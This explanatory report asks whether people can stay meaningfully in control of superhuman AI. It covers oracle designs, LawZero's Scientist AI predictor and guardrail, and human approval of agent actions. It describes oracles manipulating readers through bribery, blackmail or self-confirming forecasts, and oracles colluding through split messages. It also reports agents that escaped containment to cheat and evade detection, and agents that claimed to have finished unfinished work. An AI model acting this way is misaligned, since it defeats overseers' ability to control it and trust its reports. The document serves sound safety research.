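# Can Humans Be Kept Inherently in the Loop of AI Systems Smarter Than They Are?

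## What does it mean for people to be inherently in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a decision that an automated system might otherwise make alone. The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. If a person works the switch instead, the loop has a human in it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA and sorted control systems into those that contained a human and those that did not. In discussions of AI, "loop" has since come to mean more or less any process that ends in a decision.

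Lawmakers and companies have come to treat the human in the loop as a standard protection against machine error. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene in a system's operation and to override or disregard its output. Xie and Cullen (2025) object in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that the Act and similar guidelines do not define oversight as a distinct ability that people must develop. These rules seem to presuppose that the person can tell when the machine is wrong. That becomes harder to believe as machines improve, especially if a machine is smarter than anyone who might check it.

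### Superintelligence and agents

Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every living player. In the definition on the *hyper intelligence* page of the IEEE, an engineering association, the phrase "virtually all" domains excludes systems that excel only at a bounded set of tasks. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists three forms. Quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, speed superintelligence thinks much faster, and collective superintelligence comes from many minds working together.

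In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has a much weaker official meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so even a hospital's appointment chatbot counts. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, and that superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. This section uses that older, stronger meaning.

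Even the stronger meaning has a difficulty, because "smarter than people" suggests that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject that idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes to combine, within a single domain, superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. If they are right, there could be a long period in which a system outperforms its overseers at most things but still needs them for a few, and nobody has a reliable list of which ones.

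An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. A basic chatbot returns one output per query, so its user has one answer to check. An agent may take dozens of actions before returning a result, and some of them, such as deleting a file or making a payment, are hard to reverse.

### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for a person's position relative to the loop took shape in the debate over robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

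The definitions apply to any automated system. If the person does nothing, the machine stops when she is in the loop but goes ahead when she is on the loop. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon described as on-the-loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

These labels depend on where someone draws the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the choice to switch the cruise control on, but merely on the loop if it covers only holding a speed and a distance from the car ahead, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching text on military ethics, gives the starker example of a radar-guided missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then finds and intercepts the target with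 its own radar, so a human is in the loop for the launch decision but not for the guidance.

DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should replace the loop vocabulary with "meaningful human control" as its standard for targeting. The examples don't seem to require going that far. The labels work well enough when the speaker says which decision the loop surrounds, but speakers often don't. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary said in November that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. "Involved" would cover both an officer who picks each target and one who watches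 a screen while the machine picks them.

### Three jobs under one name

Some of the confusion comes from the history of the idea of a human in the loop, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to three lineages that each gave the person a different job.

The idea of the human in the loop as someone who prevents unintended harm comes from aviation, where the pilot watches the autopilot and takes over when it fails. The best-known warning about this role comes from the same tradition. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay, leaving her least ready to step in when it matters most.

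In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human in the loop is the person who authorises or refuses a consequential action. The reasons for having her are moral and legal as much as practical. Even if the machine chose targets more accurately than she did, many people would still want a human to make the choice and answer for it.

In the machine-learning tradition, unlike the others, the human may never see the system's decisions. The human labels examples or rates outputs, and engineers use these responses to train the system. In one version, active learning, the program selects the examples for which a human label would help it most. The human can greatly influence how the system behaves in general without having any influence over a particular decision.

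With AI agents, one person now does all three jobs. A programmer who clicks "approve" on an agent's next step is supposed to catch its mistakes, she authorises the action, and her click may become training data. So when a company promises a human in the loop, it helps to know which of these jobs it means.

### What "inherently" adds

In all three lineages a machine does most of the work and someone adds a person to it. In 2015 Louis Rosenberg, an engineer and the founder of Unanimous AI, proposed building the intelligence out of people instead. His software at the time let a group, which he called a swarm, pull simultaneously on a shared on-screen puck until it settled on one of several answers. In *Human Swarming and the future of Collective Intelligence*, Rosenberg (2015) described swarming as a safer form of AI because people never leave the loop, which makes their moral sense "integral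 to its thought processes". He inferred that an intelligence rooted in human input would very probably share humanity's values and goals, however smart it became. He also called swarming the first human-in-the-loop approach to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the history above, but he fairly clearly meant that people in his design do the thinking rather than inspect a machine's.

Ten years later, *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025) described a different system with the same aim. Large groups of people and AI agents would deliberate together by text, voice or video, and human values, morals, sensibilities and interests would "remain inherently in the loop". All four authors work at Unanimous AI, which sells the platform. That is no reason to dismiss the idea, but the word "inherently" promotes the product as well as describing how it works.

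They hope that such groups will reach "collective superintelligence", meaning intelligence greater than that of any member, human or AI. This is a far lower standard than the usual one. A group of amateurs that outscored each of its members on a task would meet it, at least for that task, without coming near the best human minds at anything.

We can say that people are inherently in the loop if the process that produces each decision cannot work as designed without them. This reading is more useful than a broader one suggested by the jurist James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites. Baker has argued that a human is always in the loop in some manner, since a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the system. That reading is too weak because it would apply to every AI system.

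People are inherently in the loop when they are a component the system needs, as jurors are in a jury trial, which can't reach a verdict without them. Other systems work without people and include them only as an added safeguard, like a second signature on a company cheque. If the bank dropped the rule requiring that signature, payments would still go through, only faster. Most of the humans in the three lineages resemble the second signature, at least once the system is running, and institutions do reconsider such safeguards. Craig Martell, then the chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Rosenberg claims that a swarm, like a jury trial, can't reach a decision without its people.

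### One scarce drug, three designs

Three kinds of design are meant to keep people involved in the decisions of very capable AI systems, and one example helps to compare them. Suppose a health ministry has enough of a new drug for 10,000 patients, but 40,000 need it. The ministry needs forecasts of who would benefit and by how much, which an AI system might well make better than any epidemiologist in the country. The ministry also has to choose between treating the sickest first, treating the youngest first, and drawing lots. Forecasts inform that choice but don't settle it, because people disagree partly about what is fair.

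The ministry could use an oracle, an AI system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. Officials ask it how many deaths each rule would prevent, or which hospitals could store the drug. After it answers, the officials pick a rule, and hospital staff carry it out. The officials' position keeps them in the loop, since the oracle's answers can affect patients only through what the officials decide.

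Or the ministry could build a human-in-the-loop system, in which a person gives feedback, approval or corrections at set points and a machine does the rest. An agent reads the patient records, ranks the patients and drafts the delivery orders. Each Monday an official reviews the list, and nothing leaves the warehouse until she approves it. (If she were on the loop instead, the vans would leave at noon unless she stopped them.) She makes the final decision, but people who approve a machine's requests all day tend to stop reading them closely.

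A hybrid collective is a group of people and AI agents linked by software so that the group makes decisions as a whole. If the ministry used one instead, it would invite 200 doctors, patients, carers and taxpayers, and the software would divide them into small conversations. AI agents would supply facts and carry arguments from one conversation to another. The ministry would adopt the rule on which the group converged. No one would have to approve an AI's plan separately, because people and AI agents would have made the rule together.

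### Dependence, authority and independence

All three designs put people in the loop in some sense. The three tests below are meant to assess whether they do so inherently and whether it does any good. The tests are this report's own. None of the works named so far proposes them as a set, although each test reflects a concern that one or more of those works raise.

**Dependence.** This test asks whether a system without its people would lose an ability or only a permission. If the ministry's official stops coming to work on Mondays, the agent stops too, but only because a line of software makes it wait. Without that line, the drug would go out on time. The oracle also depends on people only for permission, since a programmer could connect its answers directly to the warehouse. In Rosenberg's 2015 swarm, the puck would not move without people to pull it, and no small edit would change that.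 The hybrid collective is harder to classify. Without the 200 people, the AI agents that supply facts could in principle keep talking to one another and settle on a rule, so the ministry would have to say exactly what that rule lacked.

**Authority.** People have authority if judging differently would have changed which patients get the drug. Being present does not guarantee this. DiNapoli complains that the loop concept sets no minimum for how much a person must contribute, so someone who isn't paying attention still counts as in the loop. His example is a US Army system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator must authorise it to fire, but a former operator says the time available is close to the limit of human reaction time.

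People can also be in a loop for reasons other than changing the result. DiNapoli borrows a list of nine roles from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. Some of these people correct errors, some slow the process down, and some are there to take the blame. "Warm bodies" are there to preserve a job, and stand-ins may represent other humans and human values. The stand-in role is uncomfortably close to the subject of this report. The ministry could describe a panel of patients in every press release as representing human values, even if the panel never affected a single dose.

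**Independence** is whether the people formed their judgement themselves or the AI steered them to it. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a real solution only if that human can "independently see into the loop". If the oracle describes two rationing rules at length and never mentions the lottery, the officials can still choose freely between the two, and their choice decides who gets the drug, so the design meets the authority criterion. But the oracle has made a large part of the decision by leaving out the lottery.

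People can learn from an AI and still judge independently. An official who changes her mind after reading an accurate forecast has learned something, which is why the ministry wanted the system. Her independence is in doubt when the selection, order or wording of the material produces her conclusion, though the line between informing and steering is hard to draw even among humans. It helps to know whether people recorded their own view before seeing the AI's, and whether they could have checked its facts through a source it did not control. Independence is probably the hardest of the three tests to meet with a superintelligence, because persuasion is an intellectual task and a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at it than the most persuasive person alive.

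A design can pass one test and fail another. The people who label training data may be indispensable to a system but have no authority over any particular decision. The official with the Monday list has authority, but nothing depends on her, so she keeps her post only as long as someone above her thinks the delay is worthwhile. Rosenberg's 2015 argument starts from dependence, since the intelligence he describes consists of people, and concludes that it will share their values and goals. That conclusion holds only if the people's judgement changes what the group decides and is their own.

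## Can an AI that only answers questions leave the decisions to people?

The health ministry's oracle seems to leave decisions to people because its answers do nothing until officials act on them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this idea in *Thinking inside the box*, considering machines that might far exceed human intelligence. They concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

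Giving an answer is also an action, because it can change what people decide. An official who reads that a lottery would lead to 900 more deaths than treating the sickest first will probably drop the lottery. If the system gained something from her choice, it would have a reason to pick a figure that led her to make it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence among the methods a clever oracle could use, along with innocent-looking answers that slowly push events in its favour. They note that news aggregators already do a weak version of this by showing people stories that reinforce their views.

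An oracle can steer events without sinister aims. Suppose engineers reward it whenever a forecast turns out right. It forecasts that hospitals in the north will run out of a drug, those hospitals order double to be safe, and by Friday the northern depot is empty. The forecast has come true, so the engineers reward the oracle. People made every decision, but the shortage might well have happened in the south if the oracle had named the south instead.

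### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume a bad case, in which the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would manipulate readers into giving the oracle the maximum possible reward. They change the reward so that the oracle gains nothing by giving that answer, rather than trying to detect the answer.

In a *counterfactual oracle*, someone asks for a number F that will become known later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle outputs a forecast o. Almost always, the system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people see o. Once in a while, at random, nobody gets to see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure, or E. An automatic system keeps the forecast hidden, waits for the real profit, and pays the oracle according to how close it came.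 The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expectation of F (its probability-weighted average).

A common choice for S is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. Suppose the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. A forecast of 6 misses by 2 either way and scores −4. A forecast of 8 is exactly right half the time and misses by 4 the other half, for an average score of −8. In general, the expected squared error is the variance of F, which no forecast can change, plus the squared distance between o and the expectation of F. The expected score is therefore highest only when o equals that expectation.

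The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score given an erasure. A random device fixes the probability, so the oracle can raise its reward only by raising its score. If an erasure happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot influence F. The oracle then faces an ordinary forecasting problem, and its best answer is the expectation of F given E. Manipulation earns it nothing, because a manipulative answer works only if someone reads it, and in that case the reward is zero. This reasoning is attractive mainly because it doesn't get weaker as the oracle gets smarter.

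It does require a scoring system that the oracle can't corrupt, and some discipline from the people using it. If an erasure deprives the ministry of a forecast it wants, officials will be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle could anticipate it, and its best forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. So the ministry would occasionally have to manage without a forecast from any oracle.

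### What publishing does to a forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody saw. Its error fell to zero on those forecasts but not on published ones.

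For the company that would earn 6 on its own, the network correctly forecasts 6. Once people read the forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Issuing a corrected forecast of 7.8 wouldn't help, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. The only forecast that is still correct after people read it is 10.5, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o. That is 75 per cent more than the company would have earned without a published forecast.

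Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that 6 is not the right answer to give. People who ask an oracle a question know that they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't describes a situation they aren't in. This objection seems right where people react strongly to forecasts, as investors do. It matters much less for a forecast of next year's births, since a ministry reading the estimate will hardly change the number. The answer 6 is also still useful, because it is the only one of these numbers from which an investor can learn how the company would do without the oracle's help.

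A worse problem is that a question may have several self-confirming forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, most of the money and effort is withdrawn, and the chance of success becomes 0.1. If it announces 0.9, everyone commits heavily, and the chance becomes 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also confirm itself, but only precariously. Each of these answers would be accurate, but the oracle's choice among them largely determines whether the company survives, and the founder's question gives no basis for that choice.

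Heitzig would remove that choice by having the oracle report a range set by a rule fixed in advance. Under some conditions, the range runs from what would happen if the oracle gave no answer to the self-confirming value that people would reach from there. For the company above, this would be a profit between 6 and 10.5. The drawback is vagueness. In a variant that treats all self-confirming values alike, the founder learns only that her chance of success lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which she could have guessed.

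### Limiting the answer to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which has to pick its answer from a list that people have drawn up. The list could contain only "yes" and "no", and an oracle limited to those two words seems unlikely to persuade anyone to do much. For more general questions, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Unlike with the counterfactual oracle, people always read the answer, and the oracle gets its reward after they have acted on it. Each reward must depend on a single answer, because an oracle rewarded over a whole series could give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

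The same thing can happen with two oracles. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, because there are only 32 of them and someone could examine them all. Their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half comes from a safe list, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If people can't score either half until they have put the two together, both oracles gain most by supplying halves of a manipulative message. People avoid this problem if they can verify the first half, reward the first oracle for it and shut that oracle down before they start the second.

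Self-confirming forecasts also return, because people read the answers. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle names the share that will perform best over the coming week, and its reward ranges from 1 if that share comes first to 0 if it comes last. This works if the best answer is the same as it would have been had the oracle left its answer blank. They call such questions "top answer preserving". If naming any small company would make its shares perform best, every such answer is correct, and the oracle's choice determines which company's shareholders gain.

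When an oracle chooses from a short list, people can ask it questions that call for human taste. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine an oracle that picks the most promising of several research projects. People fund its choice and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out in their possibly quite subjective opinion. This brings human judgement into the reward, but it also rewards the oracle for picking projects that merely look good to the judges.

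However, even a short answer can settle an important decision. The ministry's list might read "sickest first, youngest first, lottery". Choosing among three options takes less than two bits of information, which is less than it takes to pick out one letter of the alphabet. If officials adopt whatever the oracle picks, the oracle has decided how to ration the drug. Limiting the length of answers protects the officials' independence, because it leaves no room for a persuasive speech, but it doesn't protect their authority over the decision.

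### Questions that neither design can take

The counterfactual oracle needs a quantity that an automatic system can measure even when nobody has acted on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment anyway. This is a problem for the ministry, which wants to compare deaths under three rules but will carry out only one, so the forecasts for the other two are never scored.

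The low-bandwidth oracle works only if its answers are short enough to vet in advance or can be split into pieces that people can check one by one. The best answer to each question must also stay the same once people know it.

A request to draft a plan for distributing the drug fails on both counts. If nobody reads the plan, nobody carries it out, and there is no result to measure. If people do read it, it is far longer than anything on a vetted list, and they can't judge its early pages until they have read the later pages that build on them. Much of what people now ask of AI systems has this form. Asking which rule is fairest also fails, but because no later event can show whether the answer was right. Officials could reward a low-bandwidth oracle whenever they approved of its pick afterwards, but then it would be predicting their approval.

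### A predictor with nothing to gain

Both of these designs start with a system that pursues reward and remove its incentive to manipulate. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to train a system that pursues nothing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means a system has to act), and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

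The central component of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Predictor returning 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail and gives a formal argument for its safety. The paper reports no trained Predictor, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than experimental results.

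Bengio and colleagues want to avoid implicit agency, their term for goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Today's language models learn by imitating human text, much of it from people who are scheming, flattering or trying to stay alive. Developers then reward the answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues suspect that both steps teach a model to steer its readers. This worry has become less theoretical, as Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* refers to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to evade detection.

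### Claims and facts

The first safeguard is in the training data. A program sorts every record into one of two forms before the Predictor sees it. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source made a particular statement at a particular time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page which claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset records as true only that the society wrote this. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate.

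The Predictor therefore learns to explain what people say, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue it. The hope is that even if many of those statements are lies, the easiest way to explain them will be to model liars, and the Predictor won't learn to lie itself. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting program must achieve but don't supply the program.

One objection is that almost all text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the Predictor might never learn what a plain factual statement means in, say, politics. The Predictor's proponents reply that whenever the data contain a claim, training forces the Predictor to estimate whether the claim is true, and that one fact ("this compound is toxic") often explains many claims more simply than treating each as a habit of speech. They treat this as a premise that needs testing.

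Someone also has to decide which data count as measurements, like a blood test, and which count as communication acts, like a patient's account of her own pain. The Predictor may still give her account a great deal of weight, but much of what people would want a rationing system to take seriously reaches it as people's statements. Moral claims are an extreme case. The dataset would record that a certain person called torture wrong, and Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the Predictor would converge on the moral truth, if there is one.

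### Estimating probabilities without caring about the outcome

The Predictor has to approximate a Bayesian posterior from these records. To compute a posterior, one starts with a prior, a probability for each possible explanation of how the world works, and raises or lowers each probability according to how well that explanation accounts for the data. Bengio and colleagues suggest a broad prior that favours explanations with shorter descriptions.

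An example with invented numbers shows why the sorting matters. The ministry asks whether the drug helps patients over 80, and the prior probability that it does is 50 per cent. The manufacturer has announced that the drug helps them, which it would do with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.6 if it didn't. The announcement therefore raises the probability only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent, whereas a system that accepted the manufacturer's claim as fact would already be certain. A trial then measures a clear benefit, a result with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. That raises the probability to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.04), or about 92 per cent.

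No computer can do this calculation over every possible explanation, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models considered, and not on the answers' effects. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. A companion program, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. An official could read these statements and dispute one, which would help her judge the forecast independently.

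The system is "disinterested" because nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor for what its answers bring about or are likely to bring about. Engineers may not, for instance, keep whichever version made the best forecasts after release, since that version might have done well by influencing events. Later events can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's World Cup results. He can be right every time if he predicts defeat and plays badly.

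The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks about them. In the company example, one could ask what the profit would be if the forecast were 6 (it would be 7.8) or 10.5 (it would be 10.5). A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that matches the profit it would lead to. If several do, the scaffold chooses among them by criteria that people wrote in advance and can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Heitzig offers the range rule as a candidate for this step. What happens to the founder would still depend on which self-confirming answer is chosen, but a person would have made that choice openly when writing the criteria.

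A natural objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a capable enough system might pursue it by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training does not encourage this, because the data are fixed and the system's answers cannot change them. Hudson has raised a doubt about predictors in general. If training contains only cases where forecasts have no effect, good behaviour may not carry over to cases where they do. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that training include toy situations in which a forecast changes the outcome, so that the Predictor learns to treat its own answers as causes. Only experiments could show whether it would also remain indifferent to the effects of its answers.

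### The guardrail

An honest answer can still be dangerous to release, so the scaffold checks it first. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a threshold α or more, the scaffold withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The user receives only a symbol meaning that there is no prediction.

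Using log-odds makes the guardrail strictest where harm would otherwise be unlikely. An answer that raises the chance of H from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 30 to 31 per cent adds about 0.05. With α at 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second, although each adds one percentage point. Whoever picks the units therefore decides whether the two answers should be treated so differently, which is partly a moral question.

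Bengio and colleagues also assume that the cautious option is for the AI not to answer. That is often true, but a ministry with 40,000 patients waiting may have to ration the drug this week with or without a forecast, and the lack of a forecast could also lead to deaths.

### What the safety bound assumes

The guardrail relies on the same Predictor whose answers it checks. If training produced a Predictor that underestimated harm in just the wrong places, the guardrail would let the harm through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Their Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training has produced such a Predictor at any given step:

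probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes networks before training. If a vast number of them were drawn at random and sorted into bands by their distance from the honest posterior, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks in any band. For example, if no band had more than one dangerous network in a million, and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

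The proof takes only a few lines because it just averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that the two factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor acts as guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users, each of whom comes to harm only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 replies. If one network in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards the effects of answers, so it could select for the dangerous networks only by accident.

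That calculation assumes independence only as an illustration, as they acknowledge, and the theorem doesn't need it. But the assumption makes the conclusion look much safer than it is. A single network produces all 10,000 judgements, so one systematic error, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, could make most of them wrong together. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in an appendix, where they note that dangerous networks may be far less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training score. Measuring the rarity directly looks hopeless for the bands that matter most, since a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. They write that deliberate searches for dangerous networks could refute the claim that R_shell is small but could not certify it.

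The argument requires the prior and the data to be neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to make honest answers harmful. It also requires even a perfectly honest Predictor to stay within A_safe. The guardrail doesn't guarantee this, because many answers that each stay below α can add up to a large risk, the same problem as with the two 5-bit messages. The theorem measures harm by the honest posterior, not by what would actually happen, so a Predictor that overlooks a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no sign of it.

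A Predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Researchers call the task of getting a model to reveal such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", and nobody has a general solution. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to express reasoning in sentences that people can audit, and that a network concealing its knowledge to cause harm would have to make the kind of coordinated errors the theorem covers. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, since some knowledge might never be put into words.

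### Misuse, honest error and the larger agent

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor itself has hidden aims. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists three dangers that the theorem does not cover. People may use honest answers in harmful ways. The Predictor may be wrong because it lacked data or computing power. Someone may build it into a larger system that has goals.

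LawZero plans to build Scientist AI, which only answers questions, into systems that act, and wants it to monitor other companies' AI systems and block their harmful actions. Critics often object that an AI that only answers questions will lose out to ones that act, and companies have commercial reasons to connect a good predictor to tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that the overall system can search, run code and act, as long as its agency comes from separate code that people can inspect. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) describes a possible design in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before the agent acts, alongside partly independent checks.

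This may well be safer than an agent with no such check. But a program now reads the oracle's answers, and if the predicted harm stays below the threshold, the patch goes in without anyone having to look at the forecast. An oracle was thought to leave decisions to people because its answers could do nothing until a person acted on them, which is no longer true here. People have set the threshold, but they may be out of the loop for any particular patch.

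### What is left for people to decide

People would still decide a lot. They choose the questions, define H, set α and A_safe, draw the line between facts and claims, and write the criteria by which the scaffold chooses among self-confirming answers. Bengio and colleagues insist that defining harm is a normative decision that humans should make, but they don't claim to know how to make it well. They add that a definition robust enough to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

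The Predictor can't take over this part of the work, and its makers don't want it to. LawZero explains that the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a given moral principle but doesn't care about the principle. The ministry could get an excellent estimate of what share of the public would consider a lottery unfair, but the officials would still have to judge whether it is unfair.

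These powers belong to different people, though. Engineers may have chosen H and α years earlier, in another country. The official using the system decides only what to ask and what to do with the answers, and her permission is still all the system needs from her.

Even if the official keeps her post, she may come to follow every answer. Suppose that over five years she has overruled the oracle twelve times and been wrong eleven. A sensible official would stop overruling it, and on matters of fact she'd be right to. She still chooses the rule if she only asks how many patients will die under each one. But if she starts asking which rule to use, she no longer makes the choice unless she is prepared to reject the reply, and by then she is out of practice at doing that. She might not notice the difference, especially if the oracle's advice has also been shifting her own view of what is fair.

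None of the safeguards above would prevent this, because the scoring rule, the permitted list and the guardrail all constrain the oracle, and the oracle need not do anything wrong. Bengio and colleagues include the loss of people's ability to inspect or shut down the system among their examples of harmful events. But an official's habit of agreeing develops from thousands of accurate answers, and hardly any of them would raise the probability of H enough to cross a threshold.

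The counterfactual oracle would at least make the habit visible, although Armstrong and O'Rourke didn't design it for that. After every erasure, the ministry has to choose without the oracle's help. It could record what the officials decide each time, how long they take and whether they can give reasons. If they can no longer choose a rule on their own, the ministry will learn how far it had already handed the decision to the oracle. Patients might do worse in those months, which would create steady pressure to make erasures rarer.

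## Can people keep control by approving an AI's actions?

The official who reviews the agent's list each Monday can veto its actions, unlike the officials who consult an oracle. How much control the veto gives her depends on what she can tell from a request and whether she still reads requests after the first few hundred.

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who have more experience than almost anyone else with agents that ask for permission. Their situation is fairly favourable to human approval, since they understand much of what a coding agent does and can often undo its mistakes.

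### One approval, step by step

Suppose the ministry's agent is preparing Monday's list and finds 212 patient records that look like duplicates. It asks the official for permission to delete them.

To judge this proposal, she needs to know what the deletion will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Requests often leave this out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code hidden in that script.

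The agent usually supplies a summary as well. The official's reads "remove duplicate entries", which honestly describes the agent's aim but omits how it identified duplicates. It treated two records as duplicates whenever the name and date of birth matched, and in a large country many people share both. To notice this, she needs something the agent didn't write, such as a few of the matching records side by side. Summaries can also be wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 41 per cent said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

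A person asked to approve an AI's action has to judge it, which takes time and a clear idea of what she asked the AI to do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. Respondents could pick several answers. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the first figure is probably too high.

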